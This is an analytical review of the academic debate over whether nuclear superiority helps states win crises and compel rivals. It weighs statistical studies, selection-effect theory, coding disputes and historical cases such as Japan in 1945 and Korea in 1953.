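The point about survivors is stronger. Glaser has no particular reason to choose one threshold over another, and it is hard to argue that saving several million lives would count for nothing. But his argument holds without a sharp threshold if each additional warhead does less harm than the one before, until the remaining difference is too small to outweigh ordinary differences in how much the two sides care. Glaser knows of no unclassified study that shows how quickly this happens.

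Kroenig thinks the behavior of American officials settles the matter. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger worried about losing superiority in the early 1970s, when by his figures the Soviet Union had more than ten thousand warheads. In 1979, when it had more than twenty thousand, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that it was still important to be able to limit the damage of a nuclear war by striking Soviet nuclear forces. Officials clearly did care, but wanting to limit the damage of a war is different from expecting an opponent to give way because you can limit it. James Goldgeier, who introduced the forum, adds that domestic and bureaucratic politics may also have shaped these arsenals.

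The crises can't settle the dispute, because hardly any took place under mutual assured destruction. Glaser says the superpowers reached that condition sometime between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. The most serious American-Soviet crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came earlier, and most of the later ones in Kroenig's data are on Glaser's list of crises to remove. The confrontation during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war is a possible exception. Kroenig agrees that there are too few cases from the height of the Cold War to test the two theories against each other easily. His statistics may therefore be evidence about unequal arsenals in general but very weak evidence about mutual assured destruction, where his claim is most controversial.

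More recent theory also gives warhead numbers a limited role. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional victory. Such opportunities should be rare, because the nuclear power has to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation.

### Whether the theory confuses deterrence with compellence

The argument has consequences for policy. In 2023 a congressional commission, whose twelve members included Kroenig, concluded that the United States would need a larger nuclear force, a differently composed one, or both to face both Russia and China. Preble and Ruiz (2026) attack the thinking behind such proposals in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute.

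Preble and Ruiz mainly object that superiority theorists treat weapons suited to deterrence as tools of compellence. To deter an attack on itself, a state needs only enough surviving weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in return, however many its opponent has. They quote the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that deterrence "does not depend on superiority." Like the skeptics, they doubt that compellent threats over lesser stakes are believable, and they expect such threats to provoke defiance. They argue that weapons beyond those needed for retaliation mainly suggest an intention to attack and prompt the other side to build more.

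They even reject Schelling's view that deterrence and compellence are both forms of coercion, and classify deterrence as "dissuasion" instead. Renaming it doesn't show that the threats work differently. Their main argument is that a state has more to lose from an attack on its own cities than from a failed demand, but Kroenig's version of brinkmanship already allows for that. He links deterrence and compellence deliberately, claiming that a greater willingness to run risks helps a state avoid challenges and also win the crises that do occur.

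Their criticism of the evidence is stronger. Downes and Glaser warn that a crisis may contain a compellent threat, a deterrent threat, both or neither, so winning a crisis is not the same as compelling an opponent. A tenfold advantage in achieving "basic goals" could therefore come largely from states that wanted to keep what they had.

Preble and Ruiz also accuse Kroenig of contradicting himself, because he praises the ability to destroy enemy weapons but measures the results in deaths, which they associate with attacks on cities. This objection is less persuasive, because a state that destroys enemy missiles before launch saves its own citizens, and in Kroenig's theory the number of its own citizens it expects to lose determines how much risk it will accept.

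The larger weakness in Preble and Ruiz's paper is that it discusses deterring nuclear attacks only on a state's own territory, where nearly everyone agrees that retaliation is believable. Kroenig's first reason for American superiority is extended deterrence. The United States has promised to protect more than thirty allies, and he thinks it needs the extra resolve that superiority provides to run risks for Estonia against Russia or for Japan against China. Preble and Ruiz acknowledge that such promises are much harder to believe, and that deterring and compelling are often hard to tell apart when allies are involved. But they do not show that a larger arsenal wouldn't make those promises more believable.

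## The case that success depends on how the crisis arose

A third group of scholars thinks the skeptics and the coercionists both infer too much about the effect of nuclear weapons from who won, because governments choose which disputes to enter and when to get out. If the less determined side usually leaves early, the disputes that reach a nuclear threat are an unusual sample, and comparing the two sides' arsenals may be of little help in predicting who will give way.

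### How a crisis filters out weakly motivated states

The political scientist James Fearon developed this argument in the 1990s to explain deterrence. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in four steps. A challenger decides whether to threaten a smaller state. The smaller state's protector decides whether to answer with a threat of its own. The challenger then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the protector decides whether to fight.

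Neither side in a crisis knows how willing the other is to go to war. Voters and rivals at home punish a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats. Fearon calls these penalties audience costs. They matter less to a leader who would fight than to one who is bluffing, so bluffers are more likely to drop out at each step. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) compares a crisis to a filter that gradually separates out the more motivated states.

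Suppose the protector has a formal alliance with the smaller state, so everyone knows in advance that the protector may fight. This filters out opportunists. A challenger that makes a threat anyway has already accepted a serious risk of war, and will be hard to turn back. Alliances should therefore make challenges rarer, but the protector's threats should fail more often in the crises that do occur. The alliance doesn't cause those failures, and it would still help against any particular challenger.

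Fearon illustrates this with two crises. When Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum in 1914, it already expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilization was entirely believable but changed nothing. In a 1903 dispute over Venezuelan debts, Germany expected the United States to stay out. When Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that he would have gone to war.

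The filter may also explain a disagreement over how often such threats work. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of those crises as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes among them. Fearon points out that Lebow and Stein had kept the cases with the most credible threats, where he would expect the most determined challengers.

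*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models crises as contests of endurance and finds that publicly known military capabilities and interests have no direct effect once a crisis begins. They can still have an indirect effect, because a challenger facing a strong protector will tend to start disputes over things the protector may not care about, and will often retreat if the protector turns out to care. In Huth and Russett's data, the protector's threat worked in 16 of the 19 crises where its side had an above-average advantage in forces it could mobilize quickly. Two of them were Guatemalan threats against Belize, which Britain defended. So a finding that stronger states win more crises, like Kroenig's, doesn't by itself show that their strength made the opponent yield.

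### An example with eight targets

The filtering is easier to see in an example that uses critical risks, meaning the highest risk of nuclear war each side will accept rather than give in. Suppose a nuclear power with a critical risk of 10 percent makes the same demand of eight states, whose critical risks are 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 percent. Governments can estimate each other's critical risks only roughly, so assume that either side gives up early if its own is less than two-thirds of the other's. If neither gives up early, the side with the higher critical risk wins.

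The states at 1, 2 and 4 percent comply before anyone mentions nuclear weapons. The nuclear power drops its demands on the states at 16, 24 and 32 percent. It makes nuclear threats only against the two remaining states, and wins one of those contests. The right-hand column shows what happens if a much larger arsenal doubles the nuclear power's ceiling.

| | Ceiling of 10 percent | Ceiling of 20 percent |
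|---|---|---|
| Targets that comply early | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 |
| Targets that yield to a nuclear threat | 8 | 16 |
| Targets that defy a nuclear threat | 12 | 24 |
| Targets the nuclear power leaves alone | 16, 24, 32 | 32 |
| Success rate of all demands | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Success rate of nuclear threats | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With the larger arsenal, the nuclear power gets more of what it wants, but its nuclear threats succeed no more often. The success rates are exactly equal only because of the invented numbers, but in real crises too, most of the benefit appears in disputes that never reach a nuclear threat.

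This only partly answers the skeptics. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared all military demands, nuclear or not, so they should have picked up some of the rise from four successes to six, but they found no nuclear advantage. Filtering can explain that result only if much of it happens before anyone makes a demand.

### What makes a nuclear compellent threat believable

Downes and Glaser apply Fearon's reasoning to nuclear compellence. They released a full working paper in January 2024 and published the article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, in *Security Studies* in June 2026. The article keeps the same theory and the same two detailed cases, the United States against Japan in 1945 and the Soviet Union against China in 1969. In the abstract, they now call the skeptics "pessimists" and no longer give a success rate. The 2024 version put the rate at 30 percent and contains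 the counts behind that figure.

Downes and Glaser count only cases that combine a demand to change the status quo with a threat of nuclear use, though either can be implicit. They classify both as explicit in the 1956 case, when the Soviet leader Nikolai Bulganin demanded that Britain halt its attack on Egypt and asked where Britain would be if stronger states attacked it with rockets. A conventional war that makes nuclear use more likely could in principle also convey the threat, though they regard this as hypothetical so far.

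Few famous crises meet this definition. Downes and Glaser list twenty that don't, eleven of them because the threat was meant to deter. They count fifty threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six of which included a nuclear threat. They estimate the share at 17 percent in Kroenig's data and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's.

They name six factors that should affect whether such a threat works, other things being equal:

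- **The nuclear balance.** The threat is stronger if the compeller (the state making the demand) can inflict more damage than it would suffer. Extra warheads add little under mutual assured destruction, as Glaser argued against Kroenig.
- **The compeller's own vulnerability.** Even a state with the advantage is hard to believe if retaliation would still devastate it.
- **Relative interests.** It helps if the compeller cares more about the dispute than the target does.
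- **Absolute interests.** If the compeller has little at stake, the threat looks like a bluff even when the target has less.
- **Norms against nuclear use.** The compeller may fear the political consequences of breaking the nuclear taboo or think that using the weapons is wrong. These restraints may weaken if it is losing a war over vital interests.
- **The conventional balance.** Strong conventional forces make a nuclear threat less believable, as the skeptics say, but not if winning with them would be very costly, as an invasion of Japan would have been for the United States in 1945.

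This list is close to Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, except that it adds the nuclear balance and separates relative from absolute interests. Unlike either camp, Downes and Glaser think the six factors are fairly good at predicting when a state will *make* a nuclear threat but often useless for predicting whether the threat will work.

### Crises the target could have left, and threats it did not expect

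The target often knows that the dispute could turn nuclear. It can comply at the start, after the compeller mobilizes, or after fighting begins. If it is still refusing when the nuclear threat arrives, it has already taken the compeller's arsenal into account. The compeller has also had chances to back down. Downes and Glaser expect two sides that reach this point to be closely matched in their combination of interests and military power, so they predict that some threats will succeed and others will fail, with no reliable way to tell which in advance.

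Fearon expects a threat to fail more often when the state making it had an obvious interest at stake beforehand, because only a determined opponent would still be resisting. Downes and Glaser reply that both sides are determined in such a crisis, so each should be about equally likely to prevail. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. A compeller that takes larger or more dangerous steps reveals that it cares more than the target had thought.

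In other crises the nuclear threat comes as a surprise. The target may not know that the compeller has nuclear weapons, as Japan did not in 1945, or may have dismissed the chance that they would matter. It therefore had no chance to drop out early because of them, so the nuclear balance should affect the result. In the example above, all eight targets would still be in the crisis when the nuclear threat came, and the nuclear power would succeed against four of them with the smaller arsenal and six with the larger.

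Two states already at war have taken each other's conventional forces and interests into account, so when one makes an unexpected nuclear threat, only the nuclear weapons are new, and the other factors don't regain their influence. If the compeller has no nuclear advantage, an unexpected threat can still work by revealing how much the compeller cares about the dispute. If the compeller was not part of the crisis until it made the threat, as with the Soviet Union at Suez, the target has to assess all six factors at once.

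Most real crises fall between these extremes. A government may at first think nuclear war is very unlikely and give the nuclear balance a little weight, then give it more as the danger grows. A threat that arrives before the target has fully adjusted is still partly a surprise.

### Ten threats and three plausible successes

Downes and Glaser find ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, in nine cases. They regard three as plausible successes.

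| How the threat arose | Threats | Plausible successes |
|---|---|---|
| As a surprise | US against Japan, 1945; USSR against Britain and France, 1956; US against USSR over Cuba, 1962; US against Egypt, 1973 | Japan, Cuba |
| In a crisis the target could have left | USSR over Berlin, 1958 and 1961; USSR against China, twice in 1969; US over Vietnam, 1969; India against Pakistan, 2001–02 | The second threat against China |

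The three successes are only plausible ones. The Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week as the atomic bombings, the United States made concessions over Cuba, and China agreed only to resume border talks. Two of the failures hardly count as tests, because the American threat to Egypt was very vague and the purpose of the alert over Vietnam was unclear to Moscow. The 30 percent success rate describes what happened, but with so few cases it is a poor estimate of the odds that the next threat will succeed.

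The surprise cases mostly fit the theory. The United States had a large nuclear advantage over Japan and over the Soviet Union in 1962, and both gave way. The Soviet Union lacked the means to strike Britain or France in 1956, and its threat looked like a bluff. Britain and France withdrew, but nearly all scholars credit American economic pressure. Egypt is the exception. It had no nuclear weapons, yet the threat against it had no evident effect, perhaps because the wording was vague.

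Much less evidence supports the prediction about crises the target could have left. Downes and Glaser acknowledge that only one crisis, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, involved a long series of escalating steps. They think Mao Zedong probably didn't consider Soviet nuclear weapons when he ordered the attack that began it, because he didn't expect a border skirmish to become a serious crisis. That sounds a lot like their description of a surprise. They can answer that Mao had a chance to give way after the first Soviet nuclear threat and chose not to, so the second threat was no longer unexpected. But if one reclassified the case as a surprise, every success on their list would involve surprise.

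The prediction is also hard to disprove because almost any record would count as a mix of successes and failures. The claim that the stronger signal wins is informative only if a researcher can judge which signal was stronger without knowing who won.

### Whether hidden concessions would change the count

If states often conceded before anyone made a demand, the list would leave out some of the most effective uses of nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happened much. A state facing a nuclear power that accepts the taboo would expect a nuclear threat only over something very important, and a concession that large would be easy to see. They know of none. The target also has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the target can usually still concede. The exception is a war that could turn nuclear unintentionally, but such a war would already be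 in the historical record.

Other scholars have argued that acquiring a nuclear arsenal is enough to win concessions. Downes and Glaser reply that three of the four examples offered are concessions from allies. The fourth is the United States' eventual recognition of Communist China, which had tested a nuclear bomb in the 1960s. The United States had other reasons to recognize China, including a wish to isolate the Soviet Union.

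The argument about waiting is weaker than it looks. As Schelling noted, giving in to a public threat is humiliating, so a government that expects to lose may prefer to concede quietly and call it a change of policy. Downes and Glaser's case is stronger for large concessions than for small ones, which could easily pass for ordinary diplomacy.

A shortage of hidden concessions would also be a problem for their own theory. Filtering cancels out the effect of the nuclear balance only if some states have already changed course because of that balance. Yet Downes and Glaser found no nuclear signaling in 44 of the 50 threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and they think early concessions are rare. Most of the filtering would then have to come from governments avoiding disputes they expected to lose. That is possible, but it leaves no more evidence than successful deterrence does.

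### Whether the weaker side has more at stake

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, also start from selection but reach a bolder conclusion. A state with a far smaller nuclear arsenal than its opponent risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so it will normally give in before a crisis develops, unless backing down would also threaten its existence. The weaker states that remain in crises should therefore be willing to run very high risks, and their threats should be more believable than those of an opponent with less to lose from compromise. In the London School of Economics' *The downsides of being a nuclear superpower*, Sukin gives North Korea as an example of a state that has no choice but to show great resolve.

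Fanlo and Sukin studied crises between nuclear-armed states and varied how large a gap in warheads counts as superiority. The superior side does better if one extra warhead is enough to count, but the advantage disappears if superiority requires at least twice as many. Sukin's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) reports that the weaker state deterred its adversary 82 percent of the time when the gap was at least eighteen to one, which was then roughly the American lead over China.

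Downes and Glaser agree that selection matters but reject the assumption that a small arsenal goes with large interests. Suppose nuclear war would leave the weaker state 400 units worse off than winning, and its opponent 100. If the opponent has 10 units at stake, the critical-risk formula puts its ceiling on acceptable risk at 10 percent. The weaker state needs a stake of 40 to match that. A weaker state that stays in the crisis probably does care more, but perhaps only enough to make up for its greater vulnerability, which would leave the two evenly matched. Fanlo and Sukin's conclusion requires the weaker state to have a much larger stake. That is plausible when a regime is fighting for survival, but less so in a dispute over a border.

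Downes and Glaser also object that the crises in this test include few nuclear compellent threats, so a weaker state's success in deterring its adversary is weak evidence that it could also compel that adversary. The Soviet Union tried to compel the Western powers over Berlin when it was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons. It repeatedly extended its deadlines, and Western troops stayed in the city.

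## What the statistics can and cannot show

The skeptics, the coercionists, and Downes and Glaser often discuss the same crises but report very different success rates. Much of the gap comes from how they define a case and a success. The rest is harder to fix because there are few cases, and the states with the most warheads also tend to be the strongest in other ways.

### What counts as a case

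Most cases in the statistical studies contain no nuclear threat. Even in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, Downes and Glaser found one in only 12 percent of the demands by nuclear-armed states. The other cases can help show whether owning nuclear weapons gives a state leverage, but they provide little evidence about what happens after a government threatens to use them.

Even when researchers agree that a crisis belongs in the data, they can disagree about who won it:

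| Crisis | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Downes and Glaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | The United States and the Soviet Union won | Soviet threats to Britain and France succeeded | The Soviet threat failed |
| Cuba, 1962 | The United States won | The American threat succeeded | The American threat succeeded |
| Soviet-Chinese border, 1969 | The Soviet Union won | Both Soviet threats failed | The first threat failed and the second succeeded |
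| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | India won | The Indian threat failed | The Indian threat failed |

Only Cuba has the same result in every column. At Suez, Britain and France did what the Soviet Union demanded, so Sechser and Fuhrmann count two successes. Downes and Glaser think the two countries very likely complied for other reasons. These are a fifth of all the successes by nuclear-armed states in the data. Coding them as failures would lower the success rate from 20 to 16 percent, which would support the skeptics' argument.

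The 1969 crisis is harder to code. The International Crisis Behavior database coded it as a stalemate, and Kroenig changed it to a Soviet victory. *Standoffs* counts the Soviet demand for border talks as a failure because China complied only after minor combat, yet Sechser and Fuhrmann's later case study calls the episode "apparently successful." *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev 2013) argues for restoring the stalemate coding, partly because Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island after the September settlement. Any of these codings is defensible, because the Soviet Union got its talks but China kept its troops in place.

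Splitting a crisis into pairs of states can affect the results even more. In the 1961 Berlin crisis, the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but the database records a Soviet victory, which should count against Kroenig's theory. His data, however, also pair the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, which both had fewer warheads, and include each pair twice, once from each side. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object that this turns one contrary crisis into four supporting observations. When they credited each state with its allies' arsenals, the effect of superiority disappeared.

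Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, responds with the example of Suez. The United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw in that crisis, so it would be absurd to add American warheads to Britain's. He also reports that his findings held when he excluded states with a nuclear-armed protector. Each side is right about its own example, and any fixed rule for counting allies' warheads will be wrong for either Berlin or Suez. Kroenig's treatment of France in 1961 is harder to defend under any rule, since his own data list France as having no warheads.

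### Who makes threats in the first place

A success rate leaves out every dispute in which nobody made a threat. Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel tried to include those disputes, using the same list of compellent threats as Sechser and Fuhrmann. They summarized the results in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). Nuclear-armed states attempted compellence about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in 16,000. Nuclear-armed states succeeded once in 5,000 opportunities, and other states once in 69,000.

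The gap in successes comes entirely from the gap in threats made. Sixteen times as many threats, each slightly less likely to work, produce about fourteen times as many successes. The paper therefore claims that nuclear weapons embolden states to make threats, and accepts that they don't make each threat more likely to work.

The obvious objection is that the states with nuclear weapons are also the ones with large navies, overseas bases and interests on several continents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China made 39 of the 49 threats by nuclear-armed states. The comparison group is full of states that could hardly threaten each other. Its 69 threats imply about 1.1 million opportunities, which is roughly the number you get by counting every state's chance to threaten every other state in every year from 1945 to 2001, including Paraguay's chance to threaten Mongolia.

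Sechser and Fuhrmann tested the objection by adjusting for other factors that explain why crises begin. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to issue compellent threats. This is a better comparison than the raw rates, but it is limited because few postwar great powers have lacked nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan come closest, and both had special reasons to avoid threatening anybody.

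Kroenig and his co-authors also note that nuclear-armed states aimed all 49 threats at states with fewer warheads or none, and conclude that a state must have nuclear superiority to attempt a threat at all. Forty-two of the targets had no nuclear weapons, so only seven threats are evidence about the relative size of two arsenals. Still, all seven came from the stronger side, which is unlikely to be luck. Both sides in a pair of nuclear powers have equal opportunities to threaten each other, and at even odds a split this lopsided in either direction would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

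The seven threats between nuclear powers were all counted as coming from the side with the larger arsenal, but it is harder to say that warheads caused this pattern, because that side usually had the stronger conventional forces too. The seven are a Soviet threat to Britain, three Soviet threats to China, two American threats to the Soviet Union and an Indian threat to Pakistan. The Indian case may not belong on the list, because estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlapped, as Higgins and colleagues note. American intelligence concluded after the 1998 nuclear tests that Pakistan had turned most of its nuclear material into weapons and India had not. If Pakistan was ahead in 2001, when India made its threat, then a nuclear power did try to compel one with a larger arsenal.

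States with weaker nuclear arsenals than their opponents, or none at all, made only three threats against those opponents. The only one recorded as a success is Turkey's threat to Britain over Cyprus in 1963, and Kroenig and his co-authors could find no evidence that Turkey had made any threat. If nuclear weapons explain why so few states make demands of nuclear powers, that is an example of deterrence, and Sechser and Fuhrmann never denied that nuclear weapons deter.

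There is also reason to doubt that a larger arsenal discourages challenges from other nuclear powers. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, compiled new data on the nuclear balance and found that a larger arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis. The result held across several measures of the balance. If Fearon's selection argument is right, superiority should matter most in whether a crisis starts, because governments can see the balance before they decide whether to start one.

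Suh's finding is consistent with the seven-to-nothing split, because a weaker nuclear power can start a crisis by seizing something rather than demanding it, as Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999. Crises between nuclear powers are also rare, so a statistical test could miss a modest deterrent effect.

### How fragile the superiority result is

Higgins and colleagues reran Kroenig's main analysis in a draft dated May 2013. Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each entered twice. If the United States beats the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union cannot have won, so the second entry adds little information. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping related observations, but an error in the data left him with 17 groups instead of 26.

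With Kroenig's original figures, a relationship as strong as the one he found would arise by chance about 0.3 percent of the time if superiority had no effect. Fixing the groups raised that to about 4 percent, and a stricter correction for small samples to about 7 percent. The estimated effect stayed the same size, but confidence in it fell from very strong to just short of the usual 5 percent standard.

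They then proposed seven changes to the coding and tested how likely those changes would have to be correct to overturn the result. For each probability, they generated 200 versions of the data, applied each change in that share of the versions, and averaged the results. The finding was no longer statistically significant, even at the looser 10 percent level, once they gave each of the seven changes about a 5 percent chance of being right. When they left out the change to India and Pakistan, that threshold rose to about 20 percent.

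The 5 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds, because the result was barely statistically significant before any codings were changed. Kroenig's best defense is a simple comparison of success rates, which needs no regression. Sechser and Fuhrmann had likened the record of superior states to a coin flip, since those states won only ten of his twenty crises. Kroenig replied that many crises have no winner. By his count, superior states achieved their goals 53 percent of the time and inferior states only 15 percent.

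A simple calculation shows why he has a point and how much that point depends on how the crises are coded. Sechser and Fuhrmann list which side, if any, won each of the twenty crises. If 1969 counts as a Soviet victory, the side with more warheads won eleven, the side with fewer won two, and nobody won the other seven. The table below starts with that count and makes the Higgins team's changes one after another. The last column gives the chance of a split at least that uneven if both sides had been equally likely to win.

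| Change | Superior side won | Inferior side won | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 2% |
| Code 1969 as a stalemate | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| Remove the 1964 Congo crisis | 9 | 2 | 7% |
| Code the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis as a draw | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| Treat neither India nor Pakistan as superior in 1999 and 2001 | 6 | 2 | 29% |
| Code the Korean War as a Soviet victory | 6 | 3 | 51% |

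The other two changes, removing France in 1961 and Israel in 1967, don't affect these counts. The first row supports Kroenig much better than the coin-flip remark suggests, but by the last row no real pattern remains. Removing the Congo crisis is easy to justify because the United States and the Soviet Union demanded nothing of each other over it. Calling Korea a Soviet victory is harder to justify because Chinese armies did the fighting that drove the Americans back.

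The side with more warheads was nearly always the stronger conventional power as well, a problem that better coding wouldn't solve. The only exceptions in Kroenig's data are the crises over Angola in 1975 and Afghanistan in 1979. The data contain no democracy that was conventionally stronger than its opponent but had fewer warheads. A regression can still produce an estimate for such a state, but only by extrapolating from quite different cases. When Higgins and colleagues replaced Kroenig's sliding measure of conventional strength with a simple record of which side was stronger, the chance figure for superiority rose to 38 percent.

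Kroenig's results also changed before publication. An early abstract, in a set of Stanton Foundation conference memos, describes 54 crises and reports no support for the idea that a state's stakes affect who wins. The published abstract describes 52 pairs of states and reports some support for it.

Higgins and colleagues found more consistent results for assured retaliation. States that could strike back after a nuclear attack won more often, and the relationship was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in all but two versions of the model. This fits the critical-risk formula, because a state whose arsenal might not survive a first strike has more to lose from war.

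However, the finding rests on the same few crises, and the states with the most secure arsenals also differed from the others in wealth and conventional power. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. For some effects, the plausible range ran from almost no change in the probability of victory to an increase of more than 80 percent. The paper calls the result tentative and urges "extreme caution" about drawing any conclusion from these data, which should include its own.

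### What so few cases can tell us

Downes and Glaser count three successes in ten nuclear compellent threats, a rate of 30 percent. If the ten were independent trials with the same chance of success, a standard 95 percent interval for that chance would run from about 11 to 60 percent. The record could therefore fit either a kind of threat that nearly always fails or one that usually works. Dropping the two threats that barely qualify, against Egypt and over Vietnam, leaves three successes in eight and an interval of about 14 to 69 percent.

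The comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers uses more cases but is also imprecise. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have succeeded in 10 of 49 threats (20 percent) and other states in 16 of 69 (23 percent). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 18 percentage points worse for the nuclear-armed states to 12 points better, and a 12-point advantage would raise the success rate by about half. The skeptics are right that these numbers show no nuclear advantage, but the numbers can't rule out an advantage large enough to matter to a government.

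More years of data won't help much. If nuclear weapons raised the success rate of threats from 20 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 290 threats from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of 1945 to 2001, nuclear-armed states would take more than three centuries to make that many.

Splitting the cases into smaller groups makes the statistics even less reliable. *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014), from the Washington research institute CNAS, suggests that the skeptics and Kroenig could both be right. Nuclear weapons might be poor tools of coercion in general, while superiority still matters between nuclear powers because the danger of nuclear use is greater there. The lists in *Standoffs* offer slight support for this. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in three of their seven threats against other nuclear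 powers, but in only about one in six against everyone else. But one of the three successes is the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez, and recoding it as a failure would lower the rate from 43 to 29 percent.

All of these ranges account only for chance, not for mistakes in coding the cases or for governments choosing which threats to make. Because governments make that choice, a threat against a particular opponent is not a random draw from past cases.

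### Experiments and better data

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who receives which threat. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed 117 British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

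They then read a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses that line. The threat took two forms, one in which Putin would make the final decision and one in which an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one form, and the legislators saw both in random order.

The explicit threat clearly affected public opinion. In the first sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The threat also harmed Russia's interests by making people see it as more dangerous and increasing support for military spending.

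The legislators' answers changed less. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from about 34 percent to 39 percent. Their opposition to crossing the line rose from 2.5 to 2.8 on a seven-point scale when Putin kept control and to 3.0 when the launch was automatic, so on average they still favored defying him. They thought the automated threat was no more likely to end in nuclear use than the one Putin controlled, yet they were about 9 points less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less sure of their estimate, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

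This is reasonable evidence that an explicit nuclear threat can frighten people more than a vague one, but it has several limits as evidence about coercion:

- Everyone read the vague threat first, so the comparison between vague and explicit threats was not randomized. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that this kind of design usually gives similar results to a randomized one.
- The explicit versions added that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Real targets rarely get such clear evidence.
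- No one read about an explicit conventional threat, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the word "nuclear."
- Putin is trying to stop NATO from doing something it has not yet done. That is mostly deterrence, although the authors note that one could call it compellence because it asks NATO to abandon an existing promise.

A follow-up study could fix most of these limitations by randomly assigning vague, conventional and nuclear threats and including a demand that the target give something up. It would still measure survey answers rather than decisions in a crisis.

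The most useful way to improve the historical record would be to start from disputes between states rather than from crises or threats. Researchers could list these disputes, then record who considered making a demand, who dropped the idea, who conceded early, and why. Several coders could judge each outcome without knowing the size of either arsenal, and researchers could use the method Higgins and colleagues devised to account for the coders' disagreements in the final estimate. It would also help to find more disputes in which the conventionally weaker side had the nuclear advantage, since researchers could use them to separate the effect of warheads from the effect of general strength.

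Much of this depends on knowing what leaders said in private about demands they never made. American and British archives contain a good deal of this evidence for the early Cold War. The Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani records that matter most for recent crises are largely closed.

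## What happened when nuclear powers tried to compel

Individual crises are better evidence than the totals of why a government gave way or held out. In nearly all of them, the target was under other pressure to give way, such as an approaching army or a run on its currency. So to judge whether a nuclear threat worked, we need to know what the target believed and when.

### Japan, 1945

On July 26, 1945, the Allies called on Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction." They didn't mention the atomic bomb, so Japanese leaders could reasonably expect more firebombing. On August 6 the United States destroyed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Truman then promised "a rain of ruin from the air" if Japan still refused. This is the only case in which a government threatened nuclear attack after showing that it would carry one out.

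By the next day, most of the Japanese cabinet knew that more cities might be hit with atomic bombs, according to the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Downes and Glaser cite. The cabinet still couldn't agree to surrender. On August 9 a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki. That day the Soviet Union, which had just declared war, invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Japanese leaders had hoped Moscow would help them negotiate better terms, so the invasion also ended their main diplomatic plan. Emperor Hirohito then intervened in favor of surrender. He had no formal power to overrule his ministers, but they deferred to him.

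Historians still argue over which shock mattered more. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role, and that it may be impossible to say more. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the case is a poor guide to later ones because Japan was already losing a total war and could not retaliate in kind, and a taboo against using the bomb had not yet developed. Even under those conditions, believing the threat was not enough to make the cabinet give in.

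### Korea, 1953

President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later claimed that nuclear threats had made China agree to the armistice that ended the Korean War in July 1953. For years this was a standard example of successful nuclear coercion.

Historians now doubt that a nuclear threat brought about the Korean armistice, because they can't find evidence that Washington delivered one. Downes and Glaser report that none of the ways it supposedly did so stands up to scrutiny. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, one of the supposed messengers, denied passing anything on. The death of Stalin, who had backed the war, in March 1953 is another possible explanation for the armistice. China knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and may have worried about them, but that would be an effect of owning the weapons, not of threatening to use them.

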